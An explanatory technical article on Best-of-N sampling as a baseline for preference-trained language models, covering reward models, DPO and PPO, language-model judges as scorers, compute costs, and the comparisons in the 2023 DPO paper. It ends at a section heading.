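# Best-of-N sampling as a baseline for preference-trained language models, and how its quality grows with N

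## Background: preference training and the untrained alternative

Best-of-N sampling gets better text out of a language model without changing the model. A program draws N responses to a prompt, a scoring function ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Researchers who train language models on human preferences use this simple method as a baseline that more elaborate ones should at least match. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compares it with DPO, the training method the paper proposes, and with PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for preference training. DPO and PPO change the model's weights so that it produces preferred responses directly, whereas Best-of-N has to draw and rank responses for every prompt.

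### How one prompt gives many responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network turns the prompt and everything written so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

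$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a model treated as a probability distribution over responses. Because each token is sampled randomly, two runs on the same prompt will usually diverge within a few words.

Temperature controls how random the draws are. The network gives each token a raw score $z_i$, and the program makes the token's probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T=1$, they have probabilities of roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at $T=0.5$. In the limit as $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so every run gives the same response.

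Temperature 0 is useless for best-of-N, because it produces N copies of one response and leaves nothing to choose from. In the OpenAI project described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They found that temperature 0 worked better than higher settings for single summaries, but they drew the candidates for best-of-N at 0.7.

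### From preference pairs to a reward model

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base completed a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with fragments of unrelated web text. Developers usually start by addressing this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example responses written by people to produce an SFT model. In the Reddit work, the examples were summaries that users had added to their own posts.

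However, Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation treats inventing a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones. Good examples are also expensive. According to Lambert, the field turned to comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, where a person preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. Asked who the president of South Africa was, an older model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The pair records this preference, but not the reason for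 it or how strong it was.

To get from verdicts to numbers, researchers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between them:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses of equal quality each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a quality gap of 1 gives the better response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to every response's quality doesn't change these probabilities, so, as Liu and colleagues stress, preference data can determine only differences in quality. A single score of 2.4 has no meaning until a zero point is chosen.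 Stiennon and colleagues set theirs by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

A reward model is a network fitted to estimate $r$. The usual recipe starts from the SFT model and replaces the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. Training then lowers the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. Noise in the preference labels limits how good the fit can be. In the Reddit project's training data, labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

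### Two ways of training towards the reward

With a reward model $r_\phi$ in hand, it's tempting to train the language model for the highest possible score. The trouble is that $r_\phi$ is an estimate, and a model trained hard enough against it may find responses that score well for bad reasons. The standard objective therefore charges for every departure from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

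The first term is the average score of the responses that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which training starts, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the responses that $\pi_\theta$ generates, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as $\pi_\theta$ concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely generate. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

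PPO (proximal policy optimization) optimizes this objective by trial and error. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers can't trace the score back through the sampled words to the weights, as they would in ordinary training. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, the program subtracts the KL penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded responses likelier. Clipping limits each adjustment by removing the incentive to move a probability far from its previous value in one step. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward, so that the update can depend on whether a response did better or worse than expected. This process requires substantial computing resources. For the Reddit models, the reward model and the value function were each as large as the language model itself, training ran for a million episodes, and the reinforcement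 learning of the 6.7-billion-parameter version took about 320 GPU-days.

DPO aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution on paper: the best model multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaling factor is a sum over all possible responses, which makes it too expensive to use directly. But the solution can be turned round to express the reward through the model, as $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry looks only at their difference, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model alone:

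$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first fraction is the preferred response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected response. The difference between their logarithms, scaled by $\beta$, serves as the reward gap, and $\sigma$ turns it into a predicted chance that a person would pick $y_w$. The loss is large when that chance is small. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the prediction is 50% for every pair. Training then raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly for the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. That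 weighting seems to matter. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that only raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and it produced summaries that mostly repeated the word "when".

Lambert describes preference training as now one of several components of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

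### Selection in place of training

Best-of-N is a much simpler way to use the same reward model. The SFT model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the program returns the one with the highest score. There is no loss or $\beta$, and the SFT model does not change.

Best-of-N is useful as a baseline because it separates the quality of the reward model from the performance of PPO, which is the merit Rafailov and colleagues cite. A PPO-trained model may perform poorly because the reward model gave high scores to poor responses, or because the reinforcement learning was unstable or used the wrong settings, and it's impossible to tell which from the model's outputs alone. Best-of-N rules out the second cause because it has no reinforcement learning step. It shows how well the reward model can do when it only has to choose among N responses sampled from the SFT model.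 The comparison with DPO has a slightly different purpose. DPO and the best-of-N scorer both learn from preference pairs, but DPO trains the preferences into the model's weights, while best-of-N uses the scorer to apply them at each prompt, which requires generating N responses every time.

Best-of-N sampling was in use before DPO existed. Stiennon and colleagues describe it in an appendix as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". They applied it with N from 8 to 512 and sent some of the chosen summaries to their labellers, whose judgments helped train later reward models. They also used it to test automatic measures of quality. If a measure tracks what people like, the summaries it ranks highest should be ones people like. They ran this test with up to 2,048 candidates per post, on their reward models and on ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a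 human-written one. Selection by ROUGE stopped helping at a smaller N than selection by the reward models, and at a much lower level of human approval.

The same appendix includes an early comparison of selection and training. At equal average reward, the labellers found best-of-N and PPO summaries about equally good. The appendix gives this result in one sentence without data, so it is weak evidence.

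*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made best-of-N a central method, where earlier work had left it in an appendix. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models to search the web with a text-only browser and answer questions from a Reddit forum, citing references. They used about 6,000 human demonstrations for supervised training and about 16,000 comparisons for the final reward models. They then tried reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-N, which they called rejection sampling. (Lambert uses that name for a different procedure, which also fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses.) Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its answers without selection 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO-trained version's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. PPO followed by selection was hardly better than selection alone.

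Nakano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why best-of-N outperformed PPO, but they did not test them separately. Making 64 attempts uses more computation than making one, and it lets the model visit many more websites, which the reward model can assess with hindsight. The reward model had been trained mostly on answers produced without reinforcement learning, which may have made it more reliable for selection. PPO also has training settings that need tuning, while best-of-N does not. They also found that carefully tuning the supervised model alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the PPO version, a caution that applies to every comparison of this kind.

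### The scorer and the judge

Percentages like these are win rates, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a method's output to a stated opponent's. They depend on the opponent as much as on the method. WebGPT's largest best-of-64 system had a win rate of 68% against the same model without selection, 56% against the people who had written the demonstrations, and 69% against the highest-voted Reddit answers. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues also hired new contractors as judges and gave them only minimal instructions. Ties counted as half a win in the demonstrator and Reddit comparisons. A method should score about 50% against an equal opponent, but win rates against different opponents can't be used to rank methods.

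The DPO paper compares each output with a fixed answer to the same prompt. In summarisation, this is the human-written summary, and in dialogue, it is the reply that the dataset marks as preferred. The judge, GPT-4, receives the prompt and the two texts in random order, writes a sentence explaining which is better, and then gives a letter for its choice.

In that paper, two models evaluate a best-of-N response, while only GPT-4 evaluates a DPO response. For best-of-N, a reward model learned from preference pairs first picks one of the N candidates. GPT-4 then compares that response with the comparison answer, without seeing the rejected candidates.

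The scores used to select outputs can't also show that selection improved quality. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first, so selection raises the score even if the scorer is rating something worthless. In WebGPT and the Reddit work, the evidence of better quality came mainly from human judgments. For their experiments on how results change with N, Nakano and colleagues instead used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, because human evaluation was noisy and expensive. They found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-N outputs, but they didn't extend that claim to models trained with reinforcement learning.

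## How best-of-N picks a response, and what it costs

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the program runs best-of-N with N = 4. It samples four responses independently from the reference model, and a reward model scores each one.

| Candidate | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ten minutes in boiling water, then a minute in cold water to stop the cooking. | 2.1 |
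| B | About ten minutes. | 1.4 |
| C | It depends how you like your eggs. | 0.3 |
| D | Three minutes. | −0.8 |

The program returns response A and discards the other three. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the rule as

$$y=y_{k^*},\qquad k^*=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,N\}} r(x,y_k)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are independent draws from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$. The arg max is the position of the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Adding 5 to all four scores, or doubling them, would still select A. The rule also has no minimum standard: given four bad responses, it returns the least bad one.

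### Temperature, duplicates and ties

A higher sampling temperature makes the candidates more varied, which raises the chance of an unusually good one but usually makes the typical candidate worse. Nakano and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.8 for WebGPT after human evaluations. For a Salesforce benchmark described in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected ten responses to each problem, one at temperature 0 and nine at temperature 1. On average, a random pick from the ten scored lower than the temperature-0 response, by about a fifth of the gap between that response's score and the score from perfect selection. A scorer has to make up this difference before best-of-N improves on the temperature-0 response.

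Duplicate responses leave best-of-N fewer options. If the model had written "About ten minutes." twice, the reward model would have ranked three distinct responses instead of four. Beirami and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with only two possible outputs, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if every draw produces it, which has probability $1/2^N$, or about 6% at N = 4 and 0.4% at N = 8. More draws beyond that add almost nothing because there is no third output to find. Removing duplicates before scoring saves some computation and doesn't change which response is selected.

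Tied scores are a bigger problem. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two responses to a prompt have the same reward. That is nearly true of a reward model, which outputs a number with many decimal places, but often false when a language model grades answers on a fixed scale. The program then has to pick at random among the responses tied for the top score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) gives an example of four candidates whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection obtains 0.90, but if the scorer gives all four the same grade, a random pick obtains 0.74 on average.

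### Kinds of scorer

A reward model is the usual choice. It writes no text, so N candidates need N short calls.

A developer can instead ask a language model to grade each answer, for instance from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. The literature usually calls such a model a judge, but it acts as the scorer when it is used to pick among candidates. The developer can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions, with no new preference data. Grading takes N calls, each of them longer if the model also writes an explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies grading against a rubric, a list of weighted requirements specific to each question. A response's score is the total weight of the requirements it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. With 64 candidates and ten requirements, grading takes 640 calls if the model checks each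 requirement separately, or 64 if it checks all ten in one call.

A language model can also compare two candidates at a time. In a knockout, the loser of each comparison is eliminated, so finding a winner takes N − 1 calls. In a full round robin, every candidate is compared with every other, which takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, and the one with the most wins is chosen. With 4 candidates, a knockout takes 3 calls and a round robin takes 6; with 64, they take 63 and 2,016. The knockout uses fewer calls, but a single wrong comparison can eliminate the best candidate. With 64 candidates, the best one has to win six comparisons in a row. If each comparison is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, that happens only about 26% of the time. In a round robin, the best candidate can lose a comparison and still finish with the most wins.

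A model trained with DPO can also score the candidates. Its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, is enough to rank them because they share a prompt. To compute it, the program subtracts the reference model's log-probability for a candidate from the DPO model's and multiplies by $\beta$. Suppose one response has a log-probability of −20 under the DPO model and −24 under the reference model, while another has −15 and −16. With $\beta=0.1$, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.1. Best-of-N picks the first, even though the second is more likely under both models, because the reward measures how much training raised a response's probability. This takes two forward passes per candidate but no separate reward model.

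### How well language models choose

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a scorer on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four candidates from Llama models, and GPT-5 graded each one separately from 0 to 100. Its choice matched the best candidate, according to reference scores supplied with the data, 31.6% of the time. A random choice would manage 25%. Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the scorer obtains:

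$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the scorer's picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of perfect picks}-\text{quality of random picks}}$$

GPT-5 recovered 21.0%.

That is a poor result for a grader whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole dataset. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Some questions got weak answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected this, but knowing that a question is hard doesn't help to choose among its answers. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, so it gave both answers the same grade in 67% of the pairs.

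The reference scores are imperfect, and noise in them would make any scorer look worse. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery also varied widely by model, from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 47.7%. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The four candidates came from two sizes of model and different instructions, whereas ordinary best-of-N draws them all from one model. Landesberg also ran a pilot with a single model, in which GPT-4.1-mini recovered 2.2%, but its 24 prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

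Comparing answers in pairs greatly reduced ties in a test on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5's tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and its recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both recovery figures. With four candidates, however, a full round robin of comparisons did worse than grading each answer separately. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% with the round robin and 26.2% with separate grades, and the round robin used more than twice as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% with the round robin and 79.8% with separate grades. These samples are small, but they are enough to show that an improvement with two candidates may not carry over to four.

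Zhou and colleagues found the opposite on a wider range of tasks. They tested ten language models built for judging, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and instruction following. Round robins generally beat grades from 1 to 5, but required 45 calls for ten candidates instead of ten. The grades were too lenient, and some judges regularly gave all ten responses the same high grade. Even with round robins, the best judge closed only about 18% of the gap between the temperature-0 response and perfect selection, compared with 11% for the best of three reward models. On coding problems, most judges did worse than the temperature-0 response.

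Finer grades reduce ties but don't guarantee better rankings. In training experiments with groups of eight responses, Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts on each requirement with ratings from 0 to 10. Ties became rarer in all eight settings, but one grader, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed less often with the verdicts of stronger models. They nonetheless report that best-of-N with a language model as scorer improved answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions, so selection can be useful even when it is imperfect.

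Accuracy on isolated pairs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in best-of-N. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of language models that evaluate research agents, found that scorers were less accurate when they had to pick one verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Some of that drop comes from having more comparisons to get right. A scorer that ranks the right answer above any one alternative 90% of the time would rank it above all five alternatives about 59% of the time, if its errors were independent.

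### Voting, pass@k and fine-tuning on the winners

Majority voting also samples many responses, but it has no scorer. A program extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. If five samples of a sum end in 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, voting returns 12, while best-of-N returns 15 if the scorer ranks that response highest. Voting needs answers that a program can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic better than summarization. It also relies on counting duplicates, which best-of-N can safely discard. None of the judging models that Zhou and colleagues tested reliably outperformed voting on two standard sets of mathematics problems. 70-billion-parameter models sometimes did, but mainly with weaker generators.

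Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, regardless of which answer would be selected. If each answer to a problem is right with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that ten samples include a right one is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Best-of-N returns only one of the ten answers, so its chance of being right is 89% only if the scorer always recognises a right answer when there is one, and 20% if it chooses at random. On tasks with right and wrong answers, pass@k is therefore the highest accuracy best-of-N can reach with N = k.

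Fine-tuning on the selected responses, as Meta did with Llama 2, starts the same way as best-of-N but then changes the model. Lambert describes successful versions with 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, typically sampled at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. The aim is a good training set, so the developer may keep the highest-scoring responses overall instead of one per prompt. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four responses each, the top five overall include two responses to one prompt and none to another. Best-of-N has to return a response to every prompt because a user is waiting for it.

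### A whole curve from one pool of samples

An appendix to the WebGPT paper describes an efficient way to plot quality against N. The researcher draws one pool of M responses per prompt and, for each N, computes the average best-of-N outcome over every possible subset of size N. Running best-of-N afresh for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 would take 127 responses per prompt and give only one noisy result per point.

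The calculation needs two scores for each response. The proxy score is the one the program uses for selection. The gold score stands for true quality, and in WebGPT it came from the second reward model. Sort the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest and call the responses $S_1,\dots,S_M$. Response $S_i$ wins a subset exactly when the subset contains it and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such subsets out of $\binom{M}{n}$, so the estimated gold score of best-of-n is

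$$\hat G_n=\sum_{i=n}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\,G(S_i)$$

where $G$ is the gold score. With M = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. The lowest response wins none of them, the next wins one, the next two and the top response three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

In the egg example, the responses from lowest to highest proxy score are D, C, B and A. If their gold scores are 0, 0.6, 1.8 and 1.2 respectively, the estimate for n = 2 is 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.3. The estimate is 0.9 for n = 1, 1.35 for n = 3 and 1.2 for n = 4. It falls at n = 4 because B has a higher gold score than A but a lower proxy score, and this error lowers the estimate more as n grows.

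The estimate is unbiased, but it can be noisy when n is close to M. The top response has weight n/M, so at n = M the estimate depends on only one response per prompt. A sensible design therefore makes M much larger than the largest N of interest and averages over many prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this estimator because it is less noisy and more efficient than repeated random resampling from the pool. One of the paper's experiments went up to n = 60,000, where generating new responses for every point would have taken far too much compute.

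### The cost per query and the break-even point

If one generation costs $c_g$ and one scoring costs $c_s$, best-of-N with a reward model costs $N(c_g+c_s)$ per query. A preference-trained model of the same size costs $c_g$ per query, plus a one-off training cost. Let $T$ be the amount by which its one-off cost exceeds that of best-of-N. The two methods have cost the same after

$$Q^*=\frac{T}{N(c_g+c_s)-c_g}$$

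queries. Below $Q^*$ best-of-N is cheaper, and above it the trained model is.

For the larger Reddit summariser, the 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning equal 27.6 million GPU-seconds. PPO and best-of-N both need the reward model, so the compute for training it cancels and $T$ is roughly that figure. If, for illustration, a summary takes one GPU-second to generate and a tenth of a second to score, each query at N = 64 takes 70.4 GPU-seconds instead of the 1 needed with PPO, and the break-even point is about 400,000 queries. At N = 4 it is about 8 million. A research team that evaluates a few thousand prompts would use far less compute with best-of-N, while a popular chatbot would quickly pass either break-even point.

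Best-of-N compares less favourably with DPO. DPO needs no reward model, so $T$ is the cost of DPO training minus the cost of training the scorer. If the two cost about the same, $T$ is close to zero and the DPO model is cheaper almost from the start. If the developer uses an off-the-shelf scorer, $T$ is the full cost of DPO training.

Waiting time needn't grow in proportion to the money spent. A server can generate the candidates in parallel, so 64 responses needn't take 64 times as long as one, but the user still waits for the slowest candidate and then for the scoring. A knockout adds more delay because each round depends on the one before. When a language model runs a full round robin, scoring costs N(N − 1)/2 times as much as one comparison, which at large N may exceed the cost of generating the responses.

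A fixed compute budget can go toward a larger model or more samples. Nakano and colleagues found it efficient to increase both together. For three increasing budgets, they chose 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Ordinary best-of-N finishes every response, including those that go wrong in the opening sentence. Speculative rejection, which Beirami and colleagues credit to Sun and colleagues (2024), avoids some of this work by scoring the unfinished responses, dropping the lowest-scoring ones and continuing the rest. If it starts 64 responses of equal length and drops 48 of them a quarter of the way through, it generates the equivalent of 28 full responses instead of 64. That is 56% less text to generate, though the extra scoring adds some computation.

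Dropping responses early can discard one that starts poorly but would have scored highest when complete. Block-wise best-of-N takes this approach further by sampling several short continuations, keeping the best one, and sampling again from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally reaches a similar balance between reward and distance from the reference model with a tenth as many samples. Both methods need a scorer that can predict the quality of a full response from a fragment.

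That ability is uncommon. Zhou and colleagues tested a related method, beam search, on mathematics and code. At each step the scorer ranked ten partial solutions, the program kept the top five, and the generator continued each in two ways. The best judging model closed about 14% of the gap to perfect selection. A much smaller reward model, trained specifically to score the steps of a solution, closed about 20%.

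A program can also reduce the number of scoring calls. Landesberg had a language model grade each candidate five times and averaged the grades. This raised selection accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4% in a 500-prompt pilot, but took 20 calls per prompt instead of four. A simulated version that graded every candidate once, and regraded the top two only when their grades were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt.

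### Where selection is in use

Lambert writes that techniques related to best-of-N are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, where customers pay for extra computation on each answer. That makes sense, since a higher price per query can cover several attempts. But Lambert names no product, and "related techniques" could include voting or merging answers as well as choosing one by score.

*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering competition, that used to choose answers by majority vote. Its developers replaced the vote with a language model that rates candidates from several generators for correctness, completeness and faithfulness to the retrieved documents, then picks the best or combines parts of several. They found this most effective for yes-or-no answers, names and lists. Picking the best candidate is best-of-N with a mixed pool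 of generators, but combining candidates can produce an answer that none of the generators wrote.

Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers working on open-ended questions use language-model judges mainly to produce rewards for reinforcement learning, and that using them to choose answers at query time has been little explored.

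## The comparison in the 2023 DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: continuing film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and replying to single questions. They compared it with best-of-N on the summaries and the replies, with GPT-4 as the judge. The comparison is fairly clean because, on both of these tasks, DPO training started from the same model that supplied the best-of-N candidates.

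### Film reviews, where the true reward is known

The film-review experiment shows most clearly how well DPO and PPO optimise a reward, though it has no best-of-N system. The model receives the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review and has to continue it with positive sentiment. A ready-made sentiment classifier supplies the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier ranked each set of four, which gave six preference pairs per opening and 150,000 in total, with none of the disagreement that comes with human labellers.

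They then made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO, Preferred-FT and the simpler loss that had led a model to repeat "when" in its summaries. The runs differed in random seeds or in the settings that control how far a model moves from the reference model. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the average true reward and the KL divergence. DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence.

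DPO even outperformed a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own reward. A faulty reward model can't explain that result, so PPO's weakness must lie in the reinforcement learning or its settings. Best-of-N would have been useful here because this was the only task on which the researchers could have checked the selected responses against a known standard, and sampling many short film reviews from a small model takes little compute.

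### Summaries of Reddit posts

The summarisation experiment started from a publicly available SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, known as TL;DRs ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues had collected the preference pairs on summaries from a different SFT model. DPO and the best-of-N scorer therefore both learned from summaries unlike those GPT-J itself would write, though the two SFT models had similar training.

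Rafailov and colleagues compared six systems on the test posts:

- GPT-J with a prompt and no fine-tuning
- the SFT model
- Preferred-FT, which trains the SFT model further on the preferred summaries
- PPO, starting from the SFT model
- DPO, starting from the SFT model
- best-of-N, with candidates from the SFT model

Outputs were sampled from each method at temperatures between 0 and 1, and GPT-4 compared every output with the human-written summary of the same post. DPO had a win rate of about 61% at temperature 0. PPO also did best at temperature 0, with 57%. Preferred-FT was not significantly better than the SFT model, so imitating good summaries doesn't account for DPO's result.

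DPO's lead over PPO is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, their win rates against a common opponent, 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, imply that DPO would beat PPO in about 54% of direct comparisons. In a later direct comparison, with DPO at temperature 0.25 and PPO at 0, GPT-4 also preferred DPO 54% of the time.

For best-of-N, the text reports only that DPO reached a higher maximum win rate. It doesn't give best-of-N's percentage on this task or the value of N. The most likely value is 128, because that is the largest N in the appendix's test of the baseline on the same posts. If N was smaller, the result is less impressive, since DPO would have beaten a weaker version of the baseline than the researchers had available.

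Comparing each method's highest win rate lets each use the temperature that suits it, which is fair to best-of-N because selection gains nothing at temperature 0. However, the researchers compared temperatures on the test posts, and the highest of several noisy win rates tends to be slightly too high. This affects every method in the comparison.

PPO's performance depended heavily on temperature and could fall to the level of plain GPT-J at high temperatures. DPO was much less sensitive, which is a practical advantage for anyone who wants varied outputs. This has little bearing on the comparison with best-of-N, which uses each method's best temperature.

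Rafailov and colleagues add that they did not meaningfully tune DPO's $\beta$, so its result may understate what the method can do. They used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 by default elsewhere. The best-of-N baseline may have had room for improvement too, since a better reward model would have raised it without any change to the candidates. The paper gives neither the size nor the accuracy of the reward model it used for summaries or dialogue.

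The text also doesn't give a margin of error for the GPT-4 win rates or the number of prompts, which a reader would need to calculate one. This makes the gap of 4 percentage points between DPO and PPO hard to assess. If GPT-4 had judged the two systems on separate sets of posts, each set would have needed about 1,200 posts to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference down to 4 points. Using the same posts for both systems would usually reduce that number. The difference between DPO and best-of-N is even harder to assess because the text doesn't give its size.

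The researchers also tested the trained summarisers on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. GPT-4 again compared the summarisers' outputs with the dataset's own summaries.

| Method | Win rate at temperature 0 | Win rate at temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

DPO still did better than PPO, but both were well below the 50% that would indicate a match with the dataset's summaries. This test did not include Best-of-N, so it provides no evidence on how well a scorer trained on Reddit summaries chooses among news summaries.

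### Replies to single questions

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (Anthropic-HH), which contains 170,000 conversations between a person and an automated assistant, on topics from astrophysics to relationships. Each conversation ends with two replies from a large, unidentified language model, and a label records which one a person preferred. Rafailov and colleagues tested only on conversations with a single exchange.

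No standard SFT model existed for this dataset, so the DPO paper fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a general language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred replies alone. The resulting model, the dialogue version of Preferred-FT, served as the reference model for DPO and generated the candidates for best-of-N, with N = 128. The fourth system in the comparison was the original Pythia-2.8B with two example exchanges in its prompt.

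GPT-4 compared each system's reply with the dataset's preferred reply, which a person had already selected from two.

At each method's best temperature, DPO matched or beat best of 128. The text gives no win rate for either. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a PPO model that others had trained on the same dataset, but they found no prompt or temperature that made it beat the original Pythia-2.8B. Without a working PPO model for dialogue, they treated best of 128 as a rough substitute for one.

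The DPO paper describes the outcome in two ways that don't quite agree. A figure caption calls DPO "the only method that improves over chosen summaries" in the test set, where "summaries" must mean replies. The main text calls it "the only computationally efficient method" that does so, with performance similar to or better than that of best of 128. The caption implies that best of 128 did not beat the dataset's replies, but the main text leaves open the possibility that it did, using much more computation.

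Both statements can be true if DPO finished above 50% and best of 128 finished at or below it. But if they also performed similarly, their win rates must have been close, and random variation in the prompts or the judging could have put them on opposite sides of 50%. The main text's claim is therefore safer to cite. It supports a tie or a modest advantage for DPO on this task, which is weaker than the claim for summarisation.

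Another chart shows DPO's dialogue win rate during training at several temperatures. The model reached its best performance fairly quickly, and its advantage over the dataset's replies then stayed fairly stable, with a slight decline later on. Rafailov and colleagues ask whether the decline might be overoptimisation but leave the question for future work.

### The plateau at 64 to 128 samples

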